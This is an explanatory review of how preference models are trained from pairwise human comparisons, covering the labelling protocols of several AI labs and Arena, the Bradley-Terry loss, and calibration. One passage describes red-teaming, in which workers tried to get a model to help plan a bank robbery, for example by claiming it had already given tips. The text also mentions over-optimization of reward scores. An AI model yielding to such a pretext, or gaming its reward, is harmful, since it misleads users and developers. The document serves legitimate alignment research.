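# Preference models trained on pairwise human comparisons: how labelling protocols shape accuracy as data grows

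## What is a preference model, and why is it trained on comparisons?

A preference model, which some authors call a reward model, is a language model that predicts which of two responses to a prompt a person would choose. Companies that build AI assistants train preference models on large collections of human choices, then use the models' scores to train the assistants. Preference models are useful for tasks that have no answer key. A program can check whether a sum is right, but a person has to judge whether an explanation is clear or a summary keeps the important parts. Human readers are slow and expensive, so a preference model stands in for them.

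Preference models are trained on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a person's choice between them. In a typical example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), the prompt asks what people mean by the "nuclear family". One response, in the tone of an encyclopedia, defines it as a married couple with their dependent children and traces the phrase to the nucleus of the atom. The other opens with "Oh that's a broad topic!" and gives much the same definition in a chattier tone. The person chose the encyclopedic response. For most training methods, this choice is the only record of the person's opinion.

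A preference model reads a prompt and one response and outputs a single numerical score. Developers usually build it from an existing language model. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took a model that could already write summaries and added a final layer that outputs the score. Training then adjusts the model to score the responses people chose higher than the ones they rejected. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into the predicted probability that each response is chosen. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction.

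To test the model, developers hold back some comparisons during training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) held back 5% in their standard split. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

A preference model with high accuracy predicts people's choices well, but it may not recognize good responses. Bai and colleagues compared preference models' scores for two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work. One response admitted to not knowing, while the other was fluent but gave the wrong number of electors. Researchers had written both and marked the honest one as better, yet the models scored the fluent one far higher. Bai and colleagues suspect that the example was too unlike the training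 data, which contained only text written by models. But they also did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often chose responses containing dead links.

Researchers use the scores mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy, writes a response, the preference model scores it, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy toward responses that score higher. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the scores are reliable only for text similar to what people compared. If training still optimizes the score too far, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

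Teams train an intermediate model because training a policy takes more scored responses than they could pay people to read. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained each policy on 2 million responses. They used 60,000 human choices for their summarization tasks, and got good results on writing style with 5,000, or one human choice for every 400 scored responses.

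### Why people compare and do not grade

Comparisons don't require people to share a grading scale. When people grade one response at a time, some are generous and some are harsh, and the same person's standards can drift over time. A harsh grader and a generous one can still pick the same winner from a pair. Some developers have used grades instead, and Bai and colleagues note that the dialogue model LaMDA learned from absolute ratings.

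A reasonable argument for collecting grades instead is that you can turn them into comparisons by checking which grade is higher, but not the reverse. Grades should therefore hold at least as much information, and asking for comparisons should lose some. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give numbers or to choose which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both sets.

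The people who compared did better on every task. When they judged distances between cities, 17% of their comparisons were wrong, against 46% of the comparisons derived from other people's numerical estimates. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 6% and 18%. Comparing was also faster on every task. In a task about spelling mistakes, the median time was 144 seconds for comparing and 525 for giving numbers. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by grading each and subtracting. If comparing is a separate, easier mental act, the argument about lost information does not apply.

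It is less clear how far this carries over to judging an assistant's responses. The two closest tasks were judging advertising taglines and the relevance of image-search results. Neither has a right answer, so Shah and colleagues measured how often people disagreed. Disagreement was only slightly lower for comparisons than for ratings, at 29% against 31% for taglines and 22% against 27% for relevance. On matters of taste, speed therefore looks like a better-supported reason to use comparisons than any large gain in consistency. Shah and colleagues do not recommend comparisons for every task. One comparison yields a single bit, so it is more useful than a grade only if it is sufficiently less noisy. They advise running a small pilot of both methods on items with known answers before choosing.

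Researchers who trained AI systems this way came to favour comparisons through experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially when judging the movements of simulated robots. Ziegler and colleagues report the same difficulty with scoring text, and found comparisons almost as useful as scores in tests on synthetic tasks. Christiano and colleagues also replaced people with a program that knew the true reward. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons still worked much better than learning from the exact scores, probably because the scores varied widely in size, which made them hard to predict. On Atari video games, neither method was consistently better.

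### What a choice leaves out

A choice between two responses shows which one the labeller prefers, but not how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay to move from the worse response to the better one. They compare the pair about the nuclear family with a pair whose prompt asks for common data structures. In the second pair, one response lists arrays, linked lists and stacks with short explanations, and the other is only "#NAME?", the text a spreadsheet shows when a formula fails. The value was 6.34 for this pair and 0.13 for the nuclear family pair, but a comparison records each as one win.

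This matters when a developer has to choose between improvements. Whitfill and Slocum imagine a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and a rival that wins on two other prompts through better spelling and style. The rival leads two to one in wins. They prove that no training method that uses only choices can always pick the most preferred model, because the choices do not determine which model that is.

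The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from the share of people who hold it, so a response that 95 people in 100 choose is scored much further above its alternative than one that 55 choose. Whitfill and Slocum object that real datasets usually hold a single choice per pair, so there are no shares to calculate. Developers could change that by paying for more labels, but this would not address their other objection, that the shares can be the same even when the stakes differ enormously. Nearly everyone will choose a response without a spelling error over the same response with one, and nearly everyone will choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice.

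A comparison also doesn't record why the labeller made the choice. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarization models had become "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers liked these summaries. The instructions penalized inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and some labellers seem to have treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The data could not show whether they chose a summary because it was accurate or because it was easy to check.

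### Where the method came from

Psychologists were collecting comparisons long before language models existed. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) proposed a way to measure qualities for which no instrument exists, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. An observer who sees the same pair twice does not always choose the same item. Thurstone used this inconsistency, because the proportion of judgments in favour of one item indicates how far apart the two lie on a scale. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their own version in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that Bradley and Terry had independently rediscovered a model that Ernst Zermelo devised for chess in 1928.

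Pooling comparisons from different people can hide their individual preferences, a problem that preference models still face. Bradley came to the subject through taste tests, and *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) retells an early example in which two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, comparing each pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. In the pooled results, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times, which looks like near-indifference because the judges' different preferences largely cancelled out.

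Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind brought comparisons into modern deep learning in 2017. People watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 of their choices. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model, asking people to pick the best of four texts. Stiennon and colleagues moved to pairs and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Readers preferred summaries from their smaller model, trained using these comparisons, to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues extended the format to a general assistant that showed users two responses and let them choose one. Because good human data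 is expensive, they first trained their preference models on public material such as Stack Exchange votes. In 2022, Bai and colleagues collected roughly 160,000 comparisons from open-ended conversations.

### Human comparisons today

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF with material from 2026, Lambert describes them as the tool for questions with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better. When a program can check the result, as with a mathematics answer or a software test, developers reward correctness directly. In some structured tasks, they can also build pairs automatically by preferring a response that follows an instruction to one that does not. Language models also judge responses in place of people, and Lambert considers the right balance between human and AI feedback an open question.

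Human data has become expensive. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data added about the same amount of accuracy.

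Labels also vary with how a team collects them. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely and agreed with them 77% of the time. Bai and colleagues largely left workers to their own intuitions and agreed with them about 63% of the time, though on a different and more open-ended task. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to ask how much accuracy would improve with more comparisons, and how far the answer depends on the labelling protocol. The protocol is everything that determines how people make the comparisons, from the wording of the question to the choice of workers and pairs.

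## What are crowdworkers asked to do when they compare two responses?

A contractor usually compares the two responses and answers by clicking a button on a web page. The developers must first decide who writes the prompts, what "better" means, whether workers can call a tie, and how to spot careless workers.

The fullest accounts of these decisions come from projects published between 2020 and 2024, and more recent practice is less well documented. Lambert considers the collection of preference data the most opaque part of training a modern assistant, and notes that companies normally keep their instructions for workers private. OpenAI published a full set in 2022 and later deleted it, though Lambert recovered a copy. Very few developers of open models release human comparisons along with their collection method, and Lambert's best examples are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets.

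### Choosing a reply in a live conversation

Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built the task around a chat window. The worker typed a message asking for help with any text-based task, such as editing a document or thinking through a plan. Two responses appeared, sometimes from the same model and sometimes from different ones. The worker chose the more helpful and honest response, then continued the conversation from there by typing the next message. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

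Bai and colleagues gave workers examples of good and bad replies. In one, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. Workers were told never to reward a reply that quotes $317 for October 8th, because the model can't look up fares and doesn't know when the user is travelling. A good reply states these limits, recommends a search engine and gives a rough guess of a few hundred dollars. A reply that says only that the model can't search the internet is also good, but less helpful. In another example, the assistant gives sound advice on introducing a dog to a cat, but credits it to its son Cody. Bai and colleagues classed that reply as dishonest, since an AI has no son.

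In a second version of the task, called red-teaming, workers tried to make the model behave badly, for instance by getting it to help plan a bank robbery, and then chose the more harmful of two responses. One trick the researchers suggested was to pretend that the model had given useful robbery tips the day before and ask for more.

Each conversation continued from the chosen response, so red-teaming conversations tended to get worse as they went along, while helpfulness conversations tended to get better. Bai and colleagues wanted workers to be free to exploit the model fully, but they believe this design made it harder to train an assistant that was both helpful and harmless. They recommend that teams who want harmless models have workers mainly choose the better response.

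The data came in three parts. The first contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, collected with an early model. For the second, the model usually generated 16 candidates for each response, and a preference model trained on the first part selected among them. This part contained 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and only 2,000 red-teaming comparisons. The third contained 22,000 helpfulness comparisons of responses from models trained with RLHF, which the team updated roughly every week for about five weeks. Some workers in this phase could also rewrite a response, and the team recorded the rewritten version as preferred to the original. These comparisons made up less than 10% of the third part.

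*Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar procedure for Meta's chat models. A worker wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model. Meta asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later. It collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with different guidelines. In the safety task, workers wrote adversarial prompts, as Anthropic's had, but they chose the response they preferred and also recorded which responses were safe. In 18% of the safety data only the chosen response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was.

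Those figures add up to 100% because Meta left out every pair in which the worker had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one. Touvron and colleagues give as their reason that they believe people will also prefer safer responses. That may be true in most cases, but the remaining data can't be used to test it, because the exclusion removed every counterexample.

Meta's collection was much larger than Anthropic's, with 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, as the company took on more workers and the existing ones got faster.

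### Judging answers to someone else's request

Workers for Anthropic and Meta judged responses to their own messages, so they knew what they had meant to ask. OpenAI's workers mostly judged responses to other people's text.

In the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues, workers compared two short summaries of a Reddit post. Before seeing the post, they read the summaries and wrote down what they took each one to mean, which the researchers called a "naive interpretation". They then compared the summaries with the post in view. Writing the interpretations first exposes ambiguities that workers might otherwise miss, because someone who has just read the post can fill in whatever a vague summary leaves out.

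In their instructions to workers, Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary, with the more important ones nearer the top. Capturing the essence of the post came first, followed by clarity and accuracy, with purpose, conciseness and style lower down. The researchers gave no rule for trading one quality against another, and expected workers to learn this from practice and feedback.

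A deliberately hard example shows why a rule would be difficult to write. In the post to be summarized, a bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14 fears she will break down while trying on wedding dresses in front of her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble getting her bridal party together. One summary covers both problems but adds that she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never explicitly states. The other mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses most of the post. Four workers chose the first summary and three chose the second. Most pairs in the project got a single label, so the label for a pair like this one depends heavily on which worker sees it.

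A later OpenAI project covered a much wider range of requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts for the preference model came from OpenAI's customers, and workers wrote the rest. Workers had to infer what a customer wanted, and skipped a prompt if the task was very unclear. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, the instructions suggested that workers ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. Ouyang and colleagues accept that a worker's reading of a prompt may differ from what the customer intended.

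The researchers also told workers to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The two rules can give opposite answers when a user asks for something harmful. The preference model therefore learned from a different definition of "better" than the one people used to judge the resulting assistant.

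InstructGPT's workers saw between four and nine responses to each prompt instead of two. They first rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the responses from best to worst. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 training prompts must therefore have given between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties.

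Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons, but the pairs are not independent. A worker who misreads one response out of nine can get eight comparisons wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that the pairs within a ranking were so closely related that when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the preference model overfitted in a single pass, fitting those examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. Even so, the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses probably carry much less information than 36 pairs from separate prompts. Meta instead asked for one choice at a time, mainly because this gave it the widest variety of prompts.

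### Ties and strengths

Most of these protocols recorded how strongly the worker preferred the chosen response. They differed in what a worker could do when the two responses seemed about equally good.

Anthropic's interface had eight buttons, ranging from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. It had no button for a tie, but Bai and colleagues told workers to press one of the middle buttons when two responses were equally good or bad, especially when both had serious problems. They then dropped every comparison marked with a middle button, the weakest preference available, which removed these ties from the dataset. They made no other use of preference strength and gave every remaining comparison the same weight.

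Stiennon and colleagues asked workers to rate, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. People use such scales differently, so the researchers calculated a separate confidence threshold for each worker. They expected the worker's choices above that threshold to match the researchers' own 80% of the time on average. To decide which preference model to use, they tested the models only on choices above these thresholds.

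At Meta, workers had to choose a response and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Touvron and colleagues kept the comparisons with the last label, even in their test data. That group grew sharply over the 14 batches because better models produced responses that were harder to tell apart. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties when two responses were of similar quality.

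Anthropic leaves the pairs on which workers had the weakest preferences out of its test comparisons, while Meta includes them. A preference model could therefore score higher on Anthropic's data than on Meta's without being better at predicting what people like.

### Finding workers and checking their choices

The two research teams that described their workers in most detail wanted different things from them. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that they themselves would judge to be good, and hired workers because they didn't have time to make all the comparisons. They wanted to avoid repeating the experience of Ziegler and colleagues, whose workers had favoured summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Bai and colleagues left more to workers' intuitions, and hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as good a use of money as a smaller dataset with more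 checking.

Stiennon and colleagues first made many comparisons themselves. They discussed their disagreements with a few early workers before writing instructions for everyone else. They recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid workers by the hour. New workers did paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, the workers saw straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on.

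The researchers kept checking workers' answers after the training. Between 10% and 20% of each worker's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare workers with one another and show them where they disagreed. Workers could ask questions in a chat room, come to office hours, or talk through disagreements on a video call. The researchers fired the lowest performers.

They also checked whether workers' standards changed gradually. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from the same baseline model and summaries written by people. A change in how often workers preferred the human-written summaries would probably have meant that their standards had shifted, but this rate stayed roughly constant.

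Ouyang and colleagues did more of their selection at the start. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale, using a screening test that compared candidates' rankings and judgments of sensitive content with the researchers' own. They set a loose cutoff of about 75% agreement on each. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

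Meta gave candidates four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing. The second and third checked whether candidates shared Meta's judgments. In the third, they graded and ranked answers, and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the fourth, they wrote their own responses.

Tests like these favour people who already share the company's view of a good response. This makes the labels more consistent with what the company wants, but gives little evidence of whether customers would agree. Screening may not be needed to make workers consistent with one another, since a second group that Ouyang and colleagues hired without a screening test agreed at least as often as the screened group.

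Bai and colleagues selected workers by how well they wrote. They opened the task to US workers on Mechanical Turk who held the site's "Masters" qualification, and found that about 20 people were producing roughly 80% of the data. They read those workers' conversations and kept the people whose messages were varied and sophisticated, assuming that good writers would also be good judges. Later they added workers from Upwork, bringing the selected group to around 30. The group's Mechanical Turk members were paid by the task, worked quickly, and usually supplied 80–85% of its weekly comparisons. The wider pool of Mechanical Turk workers mostly did red-teaming. Much of the helpfulness data therefore probably reflects the tastes of a few dozen people.

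Bai and colleagues considered checking workers' labels the standard way, by comparing them with researchers' labels on a small set of examples. This didn't suit open-ended conversations, where every worker was discussing something different with a model that kept changing. They also tried having workers review one another's choices, but this tended to penalize people who raised difficult topics, because reviewers were less likely to agree about responses on those topics.

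The theory that good writers are good judges remained largely untested. Bai and colleagues spot-checked workers' conversations and compared the results with the same workers' performance as reviewers, but the two matched poorly. Their measures were noisy, so this neither supports nor refutes the theory.

### Voting on a public website

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, collects comparisons from anyone who wants to use it. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of the answers, a tie, or "both are bad". A visitor who can't decide can keep chatting with both models. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

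Arena uses the votes mainly to rank models, but developers train preference models on the same kind of data. Visitors get free access to the models instead of pay, and Arena gives them no detailed instructions on what makes an answer good.

Arena doesn't train or test its voters before they take part, so it relies on automatic checks. It filters out conversations that mention names such as GPT or Anthropic, which could reveal who made an answer. Chiang and colleagues also tested a way to detect unusual voters. It compares each new vote with earlier votes on the same two models and adds up the evidence over several votes. This should eventually detect someone who votes at random or always for the same company.

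By January 2024, Arena had collected 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of fewer than three each. In Anthropic's dataset, by contrast, a small group made thousands of comparisons. Arena's total had passed 3 million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025).

To vote "both are bad", a voter needs some idea of what an acceptable answer looks like, whereas picking a winner only requires comparing the two answers. That idea can change as AI improves. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions had stayed fixed. For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. However, when voters picked a winner, they were no more or less likely to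 pick the stronger model as 2024 went on.

The same voters also became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting does not explain the rise. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as they got used to better AI. This is a good reason to rely on comparisons and to be careful with the absolute judgments some protocols also collect, such as OpenAI's ratings from 1 to 7. Standards may change less among trained workers with written definitions than among volunteers, but a developer who combines ratings from different years should still check that they mean the same thing, for example by having workers re-rate some old responses.

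Public voting has since spread to more specialized work. *DSArena* (2026) asks voters to choose between complete data-analysis reports and give their reasons. It follows Copilot Arena, which offers programmers competing code suggestions while they work, and SciArena, which covers questions about scientific literature. Arena now also sells comparison testing to companies. Lambert reports that this business reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of launch.

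### The protocols side by side

| Protocol | Question asked | Answer scale | Labels per pair | Who labels | Quality check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Which summary better represents the post? | 9 points of confidence | Usually 1; 10–20% of each worker's questions shared | Trained contractors | Minimum agreement with researchers, then regular feedback | 64,832 comparisons |
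| Bai and colleagues | Which response is more helpful and honest? In red-teaming, which is more harmful? | 8 points, no tie; weakest preferences dropped | 1, from the person chatting | About 30 selected workers, plus a wider pool | Spot-checks of workers' writing | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | How do these 4 to 9 responses rank? | Ranking with ties, plus a 1–7 rating of each | One ranking covers 6 to 36 pairs | About 40 screened contractors | Screening against researchers' judgments | 33,207 training prompts |
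| Touvron and colleagues | Which response is better under the helpfulness or safety guidelines? | Forced choice, then 4 levels of strength | 1, from the prompt's writer | Contractors who passed four tests | Entry tests and manual review | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| Chiang and colleagues | Which answer do you prefer? | A, B, tie, or both are bad | 1, from the prompt's writer | Members of the public | Hidden model names, filters and a test for unusual voters | 243,329 votes by January 2024 |

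## How are the choices turned into a model that scores responses?

To learn from people's choices, developers need a formula that converts two scores into a predicted choice, and a rule for adjusting the scores when the prediction is poor. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, and developers derive the rule from it.

### The formula and the loss

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starts with the original form of the model, which gives every item a positive strength. The probability that people choose item A over item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, people choose A three times out of four.

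A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so developers treat its output as the logarithm of the strength. If *a* and *b* are the scores of A and B, the formula becomes:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the score gap, *a* − *b*. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 1.0 predicts that 73% of people will choose A.

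Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its choices, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Developers therefore give each comparison a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose the model scores A 1.0 above B. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31.

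Training then changes the network's weights to reduce the loss. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each comparison pushes on the score gap, and the size of that slope equals the probability the model gave to the rejected response being chosen.

| A's score minus B's | Predicted share choosing A | Loss if the person chose A | Loss if the person chose B | Push if A | Push if B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
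| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 5.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Comparisons that contradict a confident prediction therefore have the most influence on the model, with a weight close to the maximum of 1. A comparison that the model already predicts with near certainty hardly changes it.

These pushes balance when the predicted probability matches the share of people who make each choice. Suppose 100 people judge a pair and 73 choose A. At a gap of 1.0, the model predicts A with probability 0.73, so the 73 labels for A each push the gap up by 0.27, and the 27 labels for B each push it down by 0.73. The totals are equal, so the gap doesn't change. This result depends on the logarithm. If training maximized the average probability of the recorded choices instead of the average of its logarithm, the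 best prediction for this pair would be a 100% chance of A.

The same arithmetic applies to careless labels. If workers click the wrong button on 10% of a set of very easy pairs, the best-fitting score gap for those pairs is 2.2, which predicts that workers will choose the better response 90% of the time, however obvious the choice is.

### The network behind the score

A language model normally ends in a layer that gives a number to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To build a preference model, developers replace this layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. They usually read the score at the final token, because these networks process text from left to right and only the output at the last position can depend on the whole response. Bai and colleagues added a special marker to the end of each text and read the score there, which had improved performance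 in earlier work. Their models received the whole conversation but scored only the last response.

During training, the same network scores both responses in a pair, and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of that difference, so the prediction can't depend on which response came first.

Training on human comparisons starts from a network already trained on language. Bai and colleagues first trained theirs to predict the next token in a large body of text, then on comparisons built from public web material, and finally on crowdworkers' choices. In the last stage they used a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, of one hundredth of the original. Stiennon and colleagues started from their summarization model and gave random starting weights only to the new scoring layer.

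That random start and the order of the training data both affected the results. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, and kept the model that did best on validation data. A small difference in accuracy between two labelling protocols could therefore be due to chance, unless the researchers trained several models on data from each.

Developers also choose the size of the network. Bai and colleagues trained preference models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Ouyang and colleagues, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used only 6 billion, partly to save computing power and partly because training with 175 billion could be unstable.

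### Learning from pairs that nobody compares twice

The Bradley-Terry model was designed for contests in which each player meets others many times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that preference datasets contain far fewer comparisons per response. Arena had collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of over 26,000 contests per model, whereas each response in a typical preference dataset appears in only one comparison. Estimating a separate score for each of *N* responses takes at least on the order of *N* log *N* random comparisons, but these datasets have about *N*/2.

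Preference models avoid this problem by calculating scores from the text. If people reject a response because it invents an airfare, training changes weights that also affect the scores of other responses with invented facts. Sun and colleagues compare this to sports analysts who estimate a new team's ability from its players or funding. They prove that if the true scores vary smoothly with the features of the text, the estimated score gaps approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows.

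This partly answers Whitfill and Slocum's objection that a single choice per pair gives no shares from which to infer how strong a preference is. The network in effect pools pairs it treats as similar. How well this works depends on whether people also find those pairs similar.

A network with billions of parameters can also memorize individual choices, in which case it no longer pools information across comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) illustrate this in *Iterative Data Smoothing* with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The data compares the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between the first two scores. In the single comparison, whichever option wins, the loss keeps falling as the winner's estimated lead grows, so full training pushes that lead toward infinity. The third option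 has a 27% chance of winning, and it then ends up scored infinitely higher than the best option.

In this example every option has its own score, so nothing stops the gap between scores from growing without limit. A real network shares its weights between responses, which helps to limit the gap, but repeated passes over the data give it more chances to fit each label separately. For this reason, both Stiennon and colleagues and Bai and colleagues went through the data only once. Zhu and colleagues propose replacing the hard labels after each pass with softer ones that take account of the model's predictions, which improved training in their experiments.

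A single pass over the data is conventional, but *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for preference models, cites several projects that got strong results from two or more. Its own experiments included runs of one, two and three passes.

### Why a ranking counts for less than its pairs

A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but these are not independent judgments. If a worker ranks A above B and B above C, then A also ranks above C. The eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking therefore determine the other 28. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, whereas 36 independent choices could carry 36 bits.

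The overlap also means that a single pass over the data can still cause overfitting. If a developer shuffles the 36 pairs into a larger dataset, the model trains on each of the nine responses eight times, which is much like making eight passes over it. This is how Ouyang and colleagues explain the overfitting they saw when they shuffled pairs this way. They fixed it by processing all of a prompt's pairs together, which also reduced computation because the network had to process each response only once. They divided the loss by the number of pairs so that a prompt with nine responses would not count six times as much as a prompt with four.

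Another approach models the ranking directly instead of using pairs. It treats the worker as picking the best of all *K* responses, then the best of those left, and so on. With two responses, this is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. According to Lambert's textbook, the developers of Starling, an early open model, used this method.

### What the numbers mean

Only the differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary, and developers usually choose one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. Bai and colleagues warn against directly comparing scores from different preference models. Before making such comparisons, they subtracted each model's average score on a common set of examples.

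The zero point can even differ between prompts, because training compares only responses to the same prompt. If a poem scores 4 and code written for a different prompt scores 2, that doesn't show that people would prefer the poem.

The gap between two scores has a fixed meaning, and developers can convert it into Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A 400-point Elo lead means odds of ten to one, and a score gap of ln 10, or about 2.3, gives the same odds in the Bradley-Terry formula, so one unit of score equals about 174 Elo points. Bai and colleagues use this conversion to compare their preference models' predictions with the rates at which crowdworkers preferred one assistant to another.

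The conversion is useful only if the predicted probabilities are right. A preference model is well calibrated if, among pairs where it gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being chosen, people choose that response about 73% of the time. Calibration is separate from accuracy. Multiplying every score by ten would leave accuracy unchanged, because the same responses would still score higher, but it would turn a 73% prediction into one of more than 99.9%.

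Bai and colleagues held back 35% of their data for this test, instead of their usual 5%, to get more reliable statistics. Their preference models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and red-teaming data were slightly under-confident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than the scores predicted.

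This is good evidence that the logistic curve fits such data, but the test pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs. Bai and colleagues had also removed the comparisons with the weakest preferences. The same models would probably look over-confident on a set that included those comparisons, since people's choices there should be closer to an even split.

### When people's choices don't fit the formula

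In Sun and colleagues' version of the Bradley-Terry model, labellers disagree because their personal biases differ. Every response has one true value, and each labeller adds a bias to each value and chooses the response with the higher total. If the difference between a labeller's two biases follows a logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula. A normal distribution gives Thurstone's model, whose curve is very similar. In both models, the amount of disagreement about a pair depends only on the gap between the two true values.

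Labellers can break this assumption as a group even if each one is consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If the data contains each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

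One person's choices can also form such a cycle, which researchers call an intransitive preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, attributes cycles to different qualities mattering most in different comparisons. A reader might choose one response over a second for its accuracy, and the second over a third for its brevity.

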